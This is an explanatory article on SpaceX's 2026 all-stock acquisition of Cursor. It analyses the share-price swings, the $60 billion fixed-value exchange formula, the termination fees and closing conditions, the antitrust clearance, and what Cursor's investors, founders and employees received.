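Between July 9 and July 31, SpaceX's share price fell on 13 of 16 trading days, from $152.16 to $108.37. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the stock had been falling almost daily in anticipation of the share release.

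Luria suggested that some of this selling was by short sellers, who borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back later for less. When the expected event arrives, short sellers who want to take their profit have to buy shares, which can push the price up just when other investors expect it to fall.

That may be part of the reason the shares rose 6% on August 6. Large investors had also been waiting for the release, because it let them buy a big block at once without driving up the price. When the market opened, a single trade of about 7 million shares went through at around $107 each, worth roughly $750 million. Many employees also had no urgent need to sell, because SpaceX had let staff sell some of their shares back to the company about twice a year.

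### The second-quarter results

SpaceX published its results for April to June after trading ended on August 4. Revenue was $7.81 billion, almost 92% more than a year earlier. Analysts had expected $6.82 billion, according to Google Finance's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*. The net loss was $541 million, down from $4.28 billion in the previous quarter. The loss of $0.09 a share was less than half what analysts had forecast.

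The next day the shares fell 13.6%. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, set a record that same day (Evans, 2026, *SpaceX left behind as US stocks rally*), so a general market decline can't explain the drop.

A rise just before the results partly explains the fall. The shares gained 5.7% on August 3 and 9.4% on August 4, and the fall on August 5 took them back to within ten cents of their July 31 close. Investors who had bought in the hope of good results may have sold once they had them.

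Roytburg discusses two other explanations. One is that SpaceX's heavy spending on AI worried investors, even though revenue was growing. The other is that traders were selling before the lock-up release, which was due the next morning. Luria's comments favour the second. Analysts were also considering the spending. The research firm Argus cited an early payback on the company's AI infrastructure when it raised its rating of SpaceX to "buy" later that week. But the results and the release were so close together that daily prices can't show their separate effects.

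### The recovery before the closing

The shares gained 35% from August 5 to August 12. Moadel attributed the rise on Friday, August 7 to Argus setting a target price of $160. The same day, Guggenheim began covering the shares with a "buy" rating, while Susquehanna cut its rating to "underperform".

On Tuesday, August 11, the shares lost some of their gain. Moadel found no new information about the company that explained the fall. Other space companies' shares moved much less that day, and a fund that holds a range of them was flat, so the cause was probably specific to SpaceX. Holders whose lock-up had just ended may have been selling to take advantage of the higher price.

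SpaceX's shares jumped to $146.15 on August 12, in the same week that the company released Grok 4.6, which it promoted partly for its coding ability. Musk also told employees that renting out computing capacity could become SpaceX's largest source of revenue as early as September, Lincoln reported. Morgan Stanley repeated its target price of $300, citing the potential of both Grok and Cursor. As in June, several pieces of news arrived together, and the price alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The shares fell 3.3% the next day, the last day of trading before the merger took effect.

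## Turning $60 billion into a number of shares

SpaceX paid for Cursor with about 464.5 million shares and share awards. Dividing $60 billion by that number gives a price of about $129 per share, less than investors paid in the IPO. SpaceX would have needed only about 285 million shares at $210.60, the price used for the "56%" headlines on the day of signing.

### The formula

The calculation in SpaceX's merger agreement has three steps:

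1. Value of a Cursor share = $60 billion ÷ Cursor's fully diluted share count.
2. Price of a SpaceX share = the volume-weighted average closing price over the seven trading days ending the day before closing (the averaging window).
3. Exchange ratio = the value of a Cursor share ÷ the price of a SpaceX share.

Cursor's fully diluted share count includes its common shares, its preferred shares (as if converted into common shares), and its options and other share awards. The companies calculated it immediately before the merger took effect. Each common or preferred share then became the same number of SpaceX Class A shares, and holders received cash instead of fractional shares.

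Suppose Cursor had 200 million fully diluted shares (an invented number). Each Cursor share would be worth $300. If the average SpaceX price was $150, the exchange ratio would be 2, and someone with 1,000 Cursor shares would get 2,000 SpaceX shares. If the price was $100, the ratio would be 3, and they would get 3,000. Either way, the SpaceX shares would be worth $300,000.

Cursor's own share count affects how its owners divide the payment, but not how much SpaceX pays. Let N be Cursor's fully diluted share count and P the average SpaceX price. The total number of SpaceX shares and awards is

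N × ($60 billion ÷ N) ÷ P = $60 billion ÷ P.

N cancels out, so only SpaceX's share price matters for the total.

This protected SpaceX if Cursor issued more shares or awards before the closing. In the example, another 2 million Cursor shares would have cut the value of each share from $300 to about $297 without raising the total SpaceX paid. Cursor's other owners likewise bore the cost of Firetiger, which joined Cursor the day before the closing, if Cursor paid for it in Cursor shares. If Cursor paid in cash, SpaceX bore the cost, because the formula doesn't adjust for Cursor's cash or debts at closing.

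For the same reason, $60 billion is the price of Cursor's shares and awards, not of its business alone. Nordqvist distinguishes this price from enterprise value, which subtracts a company's cash and adds its debts. Cursor had $2.7 billion in cash and $550 million in liabilities at the end of January. If all those liabilities count as debt, SpaceX paid about $57.9 billion for the business itself.

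### Options counted as whole shares

A stock option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed exercise price. If the share is worth $60 and the exercise price is $20, the option is worth $40 if used immediately. The agreement counts each option as a whole share, even though an option is worth less. It also fixes the $60 billion "without any increase for the aggregate exercise price", which is the total that option holders would pay for their shares.

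Suppose a buyer values a small company at $6,000. The company has 90 shares and 10 options, each with an exercise price of $20. The first column below follows the method in the Cursor agreement. In the second, the buyer adds the $200 that option holders would pay to exercise their options.

| | Cursor agreement's method | Exercise prices added |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to divide by 100 | $6,000 | $6,200 |
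| Value per share | $60 | $62 |
| Value of the 90 shares | $5,400 | $5,580 |
| Value of the 10 options, after paying to exercise | $400 | $420 |
| Buyer's cost, after receiving the exercise money | $5,800 | $6,000 |

The method in the Cursor agreement is better for the buyer. The $200 difference is the exercise money, which the buyer receives later without crediting the sellers for it in the price. Counting each option as a fraction of a share, based on its value after subtracting the exercise price, would have given the same $62 as adding the exercise money.

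SpaceX replaced Cursor's options with about 44.4 million options on its own shares. For every $10 of average exercise price on the new options, SpaceX would receive about $444 million if all the holders pay in cash. Adding $444 million to the $60 billion would have raised the total number of shares and awards by about 3.4 million.

The full effect was probably small compared with $60 billion, because startups usually set an option's exercise price at the appraised value of a share on the grant date, and Cursor's value had risen steeply since most of its staff could have received their options. Even so, "SpaceX paid $60 billion" slightly overstates the cost if that figure counts the options at their full share value.

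### The seven-day price

To find the price of a SpaceX share, the companies had to multiply each day's closing price by the number of shares traded that day, add the seven results, and divide by the total number of shares traded over the seven days. Days with more trading therefore counted for more. If a share closed at $100 on a day when 300 million shares were traded and at $150 on a day when 100 million were, the simple average would be $125, but the volume-weighted average would be $112.50.

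This differs slightly from the usual volume-weighted average price, which uses the price of every trade. As worded, the Cursor agreement counts only the day's last price, so a sharp morning rise that disappeared by the close had no effect on the deal.

Trading outside normal hours had no direct effect either. After SpaceX published its results on the evening of August 4, its shares traded at around $116, according to XTB's *SpaceX shares drop 6% after earnings* (2026). The first price that counted was the next day's close of $108.27.

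An average also makes it harder for one unusual day, or one trader trying to move the price, to change the outcome, which mattered because SpaceX's share price was so volatile. Within the averaging window, the lowest close was $108.27 and the highest was $146.15, on August 12. If the agreement had used a single day's close, SpaceX would have needed about 554 million shares and awards at the lowest price and 411 million at the highest.

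The closing date still made a large difference. The agreement required the companies to close as soon as possible, and within four business days of meeting the last condition, unless they both agreed on another date. So neither company could delay the closing on its own to wait for a more favourable price.

If the deal had closed a week earlier, on August 7, the window would have run from July 29 to August 6. The last five closing prices in that window average about $114. At that price, SpaceX would have needed about 525 million shares and awards, about 60 million more than it did.

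### A higher price meant fewer shares

The table shows the total number of shares at different average prices. The last column shows the part that would have gone to holders of Cursor's existing common and preferred stock, who held about 83.8% of the fully diluted share count at closing. The rest was for staff awards.

| Average SpaceX price | Where the price comes from | Total shares and awards | For Cursor's existing stock |
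|---|---|---|---|
| $225.64 | Highest price on June 16 | 266 million | 223 million |
| $210.60 | 56% above the offer price | 285 million | 239 million |
| $192.50 | Last close before signing | 312 million | 261 million |
| $135.00 | Offer price | 444 million | 372 million |
| $129.16 | Implied by the closing figures | 465 million | 389 million |
| $104.83 | Lowest price before August 5 | 572 million | 480 million |

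The total is worth $60 billion in every row, so if SpaceX's shares had stayed above $200 until August, Cursor's owners would have received fewer shares with the same total value.

The number of shares rises faster as the price gets lower. Near $210, a one-dollar fall adds about 1.4 million shares and awards to the total. Near $129, it adds about 3.6 million. (For small changes, each dollar changes the total by about $60 billion ÷ P², where P is the share price.) SpaceX's shareholders therefore had more to lose from a fall in the price than to gain from an equal rise. Starting from $135, a $10 rise would have reduced the total by about 31 million shares and awards, while a $10 fall would have increased it by about 36 million.

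The formula also gave the two sides opposite interests in the days before the closing. A low SpaceX share price during the averaging window would give Cursor's owners more shares, and they would gain most if the price then recovered. SpaceX's existing shareholders were better off with a high price during the window, even if it fell later.

### No cap, floor or collar

In some mergers paid in shares, the companies limit how much the number of shares can change. They may set a maximum number, or a lowest and highest share price to use in the formula. Lawyers call such a pair of limits a collar.

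The Cursor agreement has no such limit in its definitions of the SpaceX price and the exchange ratio, or in the clause that converts Cursor's shares. SpaceX also didn't mention one when it summarized the terms in its June notice to the SEC. The number of shares at closing matches the market prices in the averaging window, as it would under a formula with no limits.

If the companies had agreed to use a price of at least $135, SpaceX would have given only about 444 million shares and awards, because the average was below that minimum. At $129.16 each, these would have been worth $57.4 billion, which is $2.6 billion less than Cursor's owners and staff got in the actual deal.

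The average share price used to set the number of shares had no floor or upper limit, so SpaceX's shareholders carried the whole risk of a fall and would have kept the whole benefit of a rise. SpaceX would have needed a billion shares and awards at an average price of $60, but only 200 million at $300.

### The result on August 14

SpaceX reported the final numbers in a filing on the day the deal closed. Nordqvist gives exact figures for the first two groups in the table below, and TMTPost gives the other two to the nearest 10,000. The values and percentages are calculated from those figures.

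| What it replaced at Cursor | SpaceX shares or awards | Part of the total | Value at $129.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and preferred stock | 389,289,254 | 83.8% | $50.3 billion |
| Vested stock units | 1,752,426 | 0.4% | $0.2 billion |
| Unvested stock units | about 29.13 million | 6.3% | $3.8 billion |
| Options, before exercise prices | about 44.37 million | 9.6% | $5.7 billion |
| Total | about 464.54 million | 100% | $60.0 billion |

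A stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share, usually on condition that they stay for a set time. It vests when the employee meets the conditions.

SpaceX allocated about 391 million shares at closing for Cursor's stock and vested units. It actually issued slightly fewer new shares, because the figure for vested units is before tax withholding. The other 73.5 million were awards that may become shares later.

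Dividing $60 billion by the total gives the implied price:

$60 billion ÷ 464.54 million = $129.16.

This is a calculation, not a price SpaceX announced. It assumes that the four groups make up Cursor's entire fully diluted count and that SpaceX converted all of them at the same exchange ratio. Rounding in the last two groups changes the result by less than a cent.

The implied price is 4.3% below the offer price. The total number of shares and awards is about 180 million, or 63%, higher than it would have been at $210.60.

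#### Checking the implied price

SpaceX's seven closing prices in the averaging window, four of which are estimates, have a simple average of about $130. This is less than a dollar from the implied price, which supports the calculation.

The agreement's average also depends on trading volume. The two lowest prices came on August 5, when investors reacted to the quarterly results, and August 6, when a large block of shares became free to sell. If about 15% more shares traded on each of those days than on each of the other five, the weighted average would be $129.16. Those events make the extra volume plausible. If the estimate for August 7 is $5 too low, the simple average rises by only about 70 cents.

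The same prices confirm that the companies counted unvested units and options in full. Leaving out all staff awards gives $154 a share, higher than any closing price in the window. Leaving out only the options gives about $143, which is possible in principle but much too far from the estimated average.

SpaceX's later share count is a rougher check on the number of shares issued. The company had 13.18 billion shares on July 28, according to Nordqvist, and about 13.58 billion by October 15, counting both classes, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). The increase of about 400 million is consistent with 391 million shares from the Cursor deal and a few million from other sources, such as awards to SpaceX staff.

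#### Worth more than $60 billion by the last price

The agreement fixed the value at $60 billion using the seven-day average of SpaceX's share price. The shares rose sharply during those seven days, so the average was lower than the price just before the merger took effect. At the August 13 price of $141.29, the 464.5 million shares and awards were worth $65.6 billion before subtracting exercise prices. The part for Cursor's existing stock was worth $55.0 billion, compared with $50.3 billion at the average price.

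If SpaceX had used only the August 13 price of $141.29, it would have needed about 425 million shares and awards, or 40 million fewer. The averaging favoured Cursor's owners only because the price rose over the seven days. If it had fallen by as much, they would have received shares worth less than $60 billion at the last price. Many of them also couldn't be sure of selling at $141.29, because they had agreed to hold their shares for a time.

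### Fixed value or fixed ratio

Companies in an all-stock deal can fix the value of the payment and let the number of shares change, as SpaceX and Cursor did, or fix the exchange ratio when they sign and let the value change.

SpaceX used a fixed ratio when it took over xAI in February. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Holders of xAI's ordinary shares got Class A shares, and holders of its high-vote shares got Class B. Because the ratio was fixed, the number of shares they received did not depend on SpaceX's share price at closing.

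People who worked for xAI could choose $75.46 in cash instead of 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share that was free of restrictions. If the two options were meant to be worth the same, the companies valued a SpaceX share at about $526.59 ($75.46 ÷ 0.1433). Comparing that figure with the $135 offer price requires adjusting for any share split in between.

With a fixed ratio, the sellers know how many shares they will get but carry the risk that the buyer's share price will change between signing and closing. The buyer's shareholders know from the start what percentage of the company they will give up. With a fixed value, the sellers know the dollar value of the shares they will get, and the buyer's shareholders carry the risk that the buyer will have to issue more shares than they expected.

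The xAI merger carried almost no such risk. The companies signed on Saturday, January 31, and set the closing for Monday, February 2. SpaceX's shares were not yet trading on an exchange, so they had no daily market price that could change between those dates. Anyone at xAI who chose cash also avoided the uncertainty about what a SpaceX share was worth.

Cursor's owners had to wait 59 days, during which SpaceX's shares lost about a third of their value. If the companies had instead fixed the number of shares at signing, using the last closing price of $192.50, SpaceX would have owed about 312 million shares and awards regardless of how the price moved afterward. The table compares that with the actual terms and adds a case in which the price rises to $250.

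| SpaceX price at closing | Fixed value (the actual design) | Fixed number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $250.00 | 240 million, worth $60 billion | 312 million, worth $77.9 billion |
| $192.50 | 312 million, worth $60 billion | 312 million, worth $60 billion |
| $129.16 | 465 million, worth $60 billion | 312 million, worth $40.3 billion |

If the deal had fixed the number of shares and awards, Cursor's owners and staff would have lost almost $20 billion of the agreed value by August, and SpaceX would have issued about 153 million fewer shares and awards.

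The fixed value shifted that loss to SpaceX's existing shareholders. When the price fell, their shares were worth less and they also had to give up more of the company. If the price had risen, they would have gained in both ways.

Cursor's owners were protected only until the companies calculated the price. After that, they held a fixed number of SpaceX shares and carried the same risk as any other shareholder.

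A fixed value made sense for Cursor because SpaceX had been public for two trading days, and nobody could know in June whether its $192.50 share price would last. With a fixed ratio, Cursor's owners would have had to bet that it would. SpaceX's leaders could have limited their own risk with a collar, but they accepted a formula without one.

### If SpaceX had still been private at signing

If the companies had signed before SpaceX completed its IPO, its latest quarterly appraisal would have replaced the market price in the formula.

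The agreement counts SpaceX as a public company only if it has completed its IPO and its shares are traded. SpaceX met both conditions just one day before the companies signed, because the IPO closed on June 15, according to SpaceX's *8-K* (2026) on the conversion of its preferred stock. If they had signed on June 12, the first day of trading, SpaceX would probably have counted as private, even though its shares already had a market price.

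If an appraisal had set the share price, the number of shares would not have depended on the market price. At the invented appraisal of $100 a share used earlier, SpaceX would have given 600 million shares and awards, worth $84.8 billion at the August 13 market price. At $200, it would have given 300 million, worth $42.4 billion.

In both cases the agreement would still have put the value at $60 billion, but Cursor's owners would have gained or lost the full difference between the appraised price and the market price. SpaceX would have given them fewer shares under the appraisal only if the appraised price was above $129.16.

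## What could have stopped the deal, and who would have paid

Until June 16, SpaceX could pay $10 billion and leave Cursor independent. The merger agreement ended that option and required SpaceX to complete the purchase once the agreement's conditions were met. If SpaceX refused, Cursor could ask a court to order it to do so. Cursor had the same duty to SpaceX.

If the deal had ended without a purchase, SpaceX would have owed Cursor $4 billion, $10 billion or nothing, depending on the reason. Cursor would have owed no fee, whatever the reason. Most of the terms are public because SpaceX filed the agreement with the SEC, but it left out some of the attached schedules.

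### Approval by Cursor's shareholders

Within 48 hours of signing, Cursor had to deliver written approval from shareholders holding a majority of the voting power, counting common and preferred shares together. If Cursor missed the deadline, SpaceX could cancel the deal without paying anything.

Cursor's shareholders were unlikely to block the deal. Since April, Cursor had been collecting support agreements from certain shareholders, which included a proxy allowing someone else to vote their shares. Cursor also had to tell SpaceX about any shareholder vote early enough for SpaceX to use its rights under those agreements. The drag-along clause could then commit the remaining shareholders to the sale.

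SpaceX didn't have to close without this approval, so Cursor almost certainly obtained it. The approval may have come after the 48 hours had passed, since SpaceX could then cancel the deal but didn't have to.

Cursor then had ten business days to write to the shareholders who hadn't signed. It asked them to approve the merger and give up their appraisal rights, which let shareholders who oppose a merger have a court set a cash value for their shares. The published conditions didn't limit how many shareholders could use these rights, so a few opponents could not have blocked the deal. SpaceX's shareholders did not get a vote.

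### No other buyers

From signing to closing, Cursor could not look for other buyers, negotiate with them or give them information. The ban also covered smaller deals, such as selling 10% or more of Cursor's assets or of any class of its shares. If another company approached Cursor, Cursor had 48 hours to tell SpaceX the company's name and what it had offered.

A listed company that agrees to be bought can usually still accept a better offer if it pays the first buyer a fee. Cursor had no such right. If a rival had offered $80 billion in July, Cursor would still have had to close with SpaceX.

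### The conditions for closing

Either company could refuse to close while a court order or a law prohibited the merger. Both also had to wait for antitrust clearance in the United States and in other countries listed in an unpublished schedule.

SpaceX could also refuse if:

- Cursor's shareholders had not approved the merger;
- Cursor had failed to keep its promises in the agreement in some important respect;
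- Cursor's assurances about its business were wrong, in most cases only if the errors added up to serious harm;
- Cursor had suffered serious harm since April 19 and had not recovered;
- Cursor had not taken certain steps listed in another unpublished schedule.

Cursor, like SpaceX, could refuse to close the deal if the other company broke its promises, gave wrong assurances or suffered serious harm. Cursor could also refuse if Nasdaq had not authorized the new SpaceX shares for listing.

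The legal term for serious harm here is a "material adverse effect", meaning an event that badly damages a company's business, finances or results. Recessions, market falls, wars and changes in the law generally don't count unless they hurt the company much more than others in its industry. Missing a forecast doesn't count either, though the reason for missing it might.

The agreement also excludes damage caused by the deal itself, and specifically mentions Cursor's relationships with "model partners". If OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped supplying Cursor with models because of the merger, SpaceX probably could not have backed out over the loss.

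### The deadlines

The companies had 270 days, until March 13, 2027, to close the deal. If antitrust clearance was the only thing missing by then, either company could extend the deadline by up to 90 days, to June 11. If clearance was still missing then, only SpaceX could extend the deadline again, by up to 90 more days, to September 9, 2027.

Cursor's owners could therefore have had to wait almost 15 months for their shares, with no right to sell the company to anyone else. The companies actually closed the deal on day 59.

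### Every way the agreement could end

| Reason | Who could end the agreement | Fee SpaceX owed Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies want to end it | Both together | None |
| The deadline passes, and only antitrust clearance is missing | Either company | $4 billion, in cash |
| The deadline passes for another reason | Either company | None |
| A final court order or law forbids the merger on antitrust grounds | Either company | $4 billion, in cash |
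| A final court order or law forbids it on other grounds | Either company | None |
| Cursor's shareholders don't approve it within 48 hours | SpaceX | None |
| Cursor breaks the agreement seriously enough that SpaceX need not close | SpaceX | None |
| SpaceX ends the Compute Agreement over a "Specified Material Breach" | SpaceX | None |
| SpaceX breaks the agreement seriously enough that Cursor need not close | Cursor | $10 billion, in cash |
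| SpaceX doesn't close on time, although all its conditions hold | Cursor | $10 billion, in cash |

Several limits applied:

- A company could not use a missed deadline to get out if its own breach had caused the delay.
- A company that broke the agreement had 30 days after notice to put things right, if that was possible.
- SpaceX owed the $4 billion only if every condition unrelated to antitrust held.
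- SpaceX did not owe the $10 billion if it had ended the Compute Agreement over a Specified Material Breach, or had the right to. This presumably means a breach by Cursor.

The table leaves out SpaceX's right to cancel over late financial statements, which applied only if it was still a private company.

The agreement also describes "Termination Shares", SpaceX shares that Cursor would receive as a fee. If SpaceX had still been private, it could have chosen to pay the fee in cash or shares. Since it had completed its IPO the day before signing, it could pay only in cash, within 15 business days. The passages about shares are probably left over from April, when SpaceX was still private.

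### How the fees relate to April's $10 billion

The agreement calls the $10 billion the "Total Fee" and the $4 billion the "Regulatory Total Fee". SpaceX could never owe both. In each case, 15% is a termination fee and 85% is a deferred payment for Cursor's services under the Compute Agreement:

| | Termination fee | Payment for services |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
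| $4 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.4 billion |

The $10 billion is the same amount as in April and has the same two parts. Under the option, SpaceX could choose to pay it instead of buying Cursor, but under the merger agreement only Cursor could end the deal and claim the money.

If SpaceX refused to close, Cursor could instead seek specific performance, a court order to do what a contract requires. Both companies had agreed that money would not be an adequate remedy for a breach. They had also agreed to bring any lawsuit in the Texas Business Court in Dallas if that court could hear it. Cursor could ask for both the order and the fee but receive only one.

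To see which Cursor would have preferred, let S be its value as an independent company, in billions of dollars and before any fee. With the fee, its owners would have a company worth S + 10. With a forced closing, they would have SpaceX shares worth about 60. Forcing the closing is better for them when

60 > S + 10, or S < 50.

Under the option, SpaceX was better off walking away if Cursor was worth less than $50 billion to it, assuming its own shares were worth their market price. So if both sides valued Cursor equally, Cursor's owners would have insisted on closing exactly when SpaceX wanted to walk away.

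A lawsuit would have taken time, and a court might have refused to force a merger of this size. Cursor might therefore have settled for less than $60 billion, but it would have had a right to $10 billion if negotiations failed.

Cursor could also have sued for damages if SpaceX deliberately broke the agreement, including for its shareholders' losses. Accepting the fee would have ended all such claims. The penalty for paying the fee late was small, because the agreement capped interest and legal costs at $10 million in total. At an assumed rate of 6% a year, interest on $10 billion would reach that cap in about six days.

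### Could a fall in SpaceX's share price stop the deal?

SpaceX's shares fell 44%, from a close of $192.50 on the last trading day before the signing to $108.27 on August 5. The fall did not give either company the right to cancel the deal.

None of SpaceX's conditions for closing concerned its own share price. It had agreed to hand over as many shares as it took to make up $60 billion.

Cursor could refuse to close if SpaceX suffered a material adverse effect. A change in the price or trading volume of SpaceX's shares did not count as one "in and of itself", but the cause of the change could. For example, if a technical failure had disabled most of Starlink's satellites and SpaceX's share price had halved, Cursor could have argued that losing the satellites was a material adverse effect.

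Such an argument would have been hard to make in August 2026, because SpaceX had just reported that its revenue had almost doubled in a year and that its loss had shrunk since the previous quarter. Cursor's owners also had little reason to leave the deal, since the formula gave them more shares as SpaceX's share price fell.

The fall in the share price gave SpaceX a stronger reason to regret signing. Suppose its leaders believed a share was really worth $192.50. At the $129.16 implied by the closing figures, SpaceX had to give up shares and awards that they would have valued at about $89 billion. If SpaceX had still held only the option, it could have paid $10 billion in cash instead of buying Cursor. Buying would then have made sense only if Cursor was worth more to SpaceX than the difference, about $79 billion.

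The option let SpaceX keep that choice until late in the year. By signing in June, SpaceX committed itself before it could see where its share price would settle. If the price had risen, signing early would have made no difference to that choice, because SpaceX would have wanted to buy anyway.

### The antitrust review

#### Objections before the signing

Ketan Ahuja argued on ProMarket, a competition policy website, that courts should ban the purchase. Ahuja wrote that AI coding agents gave consumers a lot for very low fees, but that the market was narrowing, with Anthropic in the lead. Ahuja argued that only competition would preserve those benefits, so large technology companies should have to build their own agents rather than buy them.

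IPWatchdog's *Re-Spacing Cursor in the AI Stack* (May 21, 2026) gave a milder assessment, arguing that regulators should review the deal as a vertical merger. Vertical mergers join companies at different stages of supply, such as a maker of AI models and a company that builds products with them. Competition authorities usually worry most about horizontal mergers, which join direct competitors. The article acknowledged some direct competition, since xAI had released a coding model, grok-code-fast-1, and Cursor's Composer overlapped with Grok, but it described the overlap as marginal.

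Ahuja's case is strongest if SpaceX would otherwise have become a serious competitor to Cursor. SpaceX had the computing power and had already released coding products, but few businesses had adopted its AI. Cursor had been about to raise money as an independent company. The purchase therefore removed a possible future rival more than an established one.

A vertical merger can harm competition too. Cursor let developers choose among several companies' models, and under SpaceX it might have a reason to favour Grok. That would matter less if developers could easily switch to Codex or Claude Code.

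#### What the companies had to do

In the United States, companies planning certain large mergers must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, normally 30 days, before closing. The agencies can end the wait early, as they did for the mergers listed in the FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026). SpaceX and Cursor had 20 business days from signing, until mid-July, to submit their notification.

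SpaceX led the dealings with regulators and paid the filing fees. Neither company could agree to give an agency more time without the other's consent. Both had to use "reasonable best efforts" to obtain clearance, but that clause doesn't explicitly require SpaceX to sell any part of its business to satisfy a regulator.

This duty mattered because the two fees differed by $6 billion. If SpaceX had wanted to back out after signing, its cheapest option might have been to let the antitrust review fail and pay $4 billion. But if it had deliberately neglected the review, Cursor could have treated that as a breach and claimed $10 billion, or asked a court to order SpaceX to carry out its duty.

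#### Clearance between June and August

Australia's competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), announced its review on July 1, according to MLex's *SpaceX-Anysphere deal to be reviewed by Australia antitrust regulator* (2026). It asked for comments by July 8, which did not mean that it objected to the deal. When describing the companies, it noted that SpaceX already had an AI coding tool, Grok Build, and that Grok was one of the models available in Cursor.

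Since January 1 of that year, Australia has required companies to notify the ACCC of any acquisition above certain thresholds and wait for its approval. A deal that needs approval and closes without it is automatically void, according to Chambers and Partners' *Merger Control 2026 Comparisons* (2026). So if the Cursor deal was above the thresholds, the companies had a strong reason to wait for Australia's approval, even if it was not on their own list of required clearances.

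On August 13, SatNews (2026), a satellite industry news site, wrote that US reviews had been "approaching completion" on August 7 and that the companies expected to close the deal before the end of the month. It didn't name a source or give a date for the clearance.

The companies had to close the deal within four business days of meeting the last condition. Since it closed on Friday, August 14, they probably met that condition on Monday, August 10 or later. If a 30-day waiting period in the United States ended that week, it would have begun in mid-July, when their notification was due. The last clearance could also have come from Australia or another country.

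The deal closed quickly, which suggests that the US agencies did not open an in-depth investigation, as these usually take many months. Because the deal closed, SpaceX owed neither fee, and Cursor's owners received their shares seven months before the first deadline.

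## What Cursor's owners and staff received, and when they could sell

When the merger closed, SpaceX converted every Cursor share, stock unit and option into a SpaceX equivalent at the same exchange ratio. How soon holders could sell depended on what they had held before. An employee whose units vested that autumn may have been able to sell within weeks, while an outside investor became a SpaceX shareholder immediately but probably couldn't sell on Nasdaq until February 2027.

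### An outside investor with preferred shares

Cursor raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion, The Next Web reported. A fund that put $10 million into that round had a stake worth about $20.5 million at the $60 billion SpaceX paid, or about 159,000 Class A shares at the $129.16 share price implied by the closing figures. The same investment in June 2025, when Cursor was valued at $9.9 billion, would have become about $61 million. Both estimates are somewhat too high because they ignore any shares Cursor issued after each round.

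The fund lost its right to be paid before other shareholders when it exchanged its preferred shares. That right had no value at a price of $60 billion, because every investor was getting back more than it had put in.

To collect the new shares, the fund had to return a tax form and a form called a letter of transmittal. SpaceX or its exchange agent, the financial institution handling the swap, had to send out the letter within five business days of the closing, by August 21. If a holder didn't respond within nine months, SpaceX could take the shares back from the agent but still owed them to the holder. The agent combined the fractional shares, sold them on the market and divided the money among the holders.

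### A founder

Cursor's four founders each had a 4.5% stake, according to Fortune (2026). If that is a percentage of the fully diluted share count, which includes staff options and units, each stake became about 20.9 million Class A shares, worth $2.7 billion at the average price. If the count excludes them, each stake became about 17.5 million shares, worth $2.3 billion.

Some of these shares may have come with a new vesting condition. Before June 16, certain shareholders who worked for Cursor signed "Revest Agreements" with SpaceX and Cursor. Cursor then had to use its "reasonable best efforts" to get the remaining people on an unpublished list to sign before the closing.

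Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* explains that companies commonly use such agreements to keep important staff after a takeover. A person who already owns shares agrees to earn some of them again by staying. For example, a founder with 20 million shares might agree to revest 12 million of them in equal parts over three years (invented terms). If the founder left after one year, 4 million of those 12 million would have revested, so the founder would lose 8 million shares and keep 12 million in total.

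The periods and percentages aren't public, because SpaceX attached a standard Revest Agreement to the merger agreement as Exhibit B but left its text out of the public filing. The filing also doesn't name the people who signed. The founders who still worked at Cursor are the most likely signers, because losing them would have hurt SpaceX most.

One founder, Arvid Lunnemark, was probably exempt from having to stay to earn his shares, because he had reportedly already left. The Next Web reported in April that he left in October 2025 to start an AI safety lab, although Fortune described all four founders as celebrating at Cursor's headquarters in June.

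### An employee with unvested units

An employee's unvested Cursor units became unvested SpaceX units with the same vesting dates. If the exchange ratio were 2, for example, 1,000 Cursor units would become 2,000 SpaceX units. Some awards may already have had terms that made them vest early if the employee lost their job after a takeover. SpaceX also agreed to protections for staff who lost their jobs, but it didn't publish the details.

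Some units had vested before the closing, but Cursor hadn't yet delivered the shares for them. These units became Class A shares, minus any that SpaceX withheld for tax. Instead of units, some employees held restricted shares, which an employee owns from the start but can lose by leaving too soon. These became restricted SpaceX shares on the same terms.

For a year after the closing, SpaceX couldn't reduce any remaining employee's combined base pay and target cash bonus, or worsen their severance terms. This promise didn't cover new share awards, which often make up a large part of pay at a startup.

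### An employee with options

SpaceX converted options in two steps. It multiplied the number of shares by the exchange ratio and divided the exercise price by it.

Suppose a Cursor share is worth $300 and a SpaceX share $150, so the ratio is 2. An early employee has options on 1,000 Cursor shares at an exercise price of $30:

- Shares: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 SpaceX shares.
- Exercise price: $30 ÷ 2 = $15.
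- Value before: 1,000 × ($300 − $30) = $270,000.
- Value after: 2,000 × ($150 − $15) = $270,000.

The conversion itself neither adds nor removes value, apart from rounding. SpaceX rounded the number of shares down and the exercise price up to the next cent, so the employee could lose a few dollars. (It rounded units up.)

After the conversion, the value of the options depended on SpaceX's share price. The table compares the early employee with a colleague who joined much later, when the exercise price was $240 per Cursor share, or $120 after conversion. It also includes someone with 2,000 SpaceX units.

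| SpaceX share price | 2,000 units | 2,000 options at $15 | 2,000 options at $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200,000 | $170,000 | $0 |
| $150 | $300,000 | $270,000 | $60,000 |
| $200 | $400,000 | $370,000 | $160,000 |

The option values are what the holder would gain by exercising immediately. If the share price fell by a third, from $150 to $100, the units would lose a third of their value, while the late employee would gain nothing by exercising the options, though they could still become valuable if the price recovered before they expired. People who joined Cursor shortly before the deal therefore probably had the riskiest awards, relative to their value at closing.

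### Why the new shares couldn't all be sold at once

#### No public registration

A company normally has to register shares with the SEC before it sells them to the public. SpaceX issued shares to Cursor's owners under an exemption for private transactions, so it didn't have to prepare a registration statement for the merger. As a result, the owners received restricted shares, which they can't freely resell on an exchange.

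Holders usually sell restricted shares under the SEC's Rule 144. If a company files regular reports, as SpaceX does, holders who have no control over it can sell after six months if its reports are up to date, and after a year even if they aren't. Directors, senior executives and others with control over the company face further limits, including on how much they can sell at a time.

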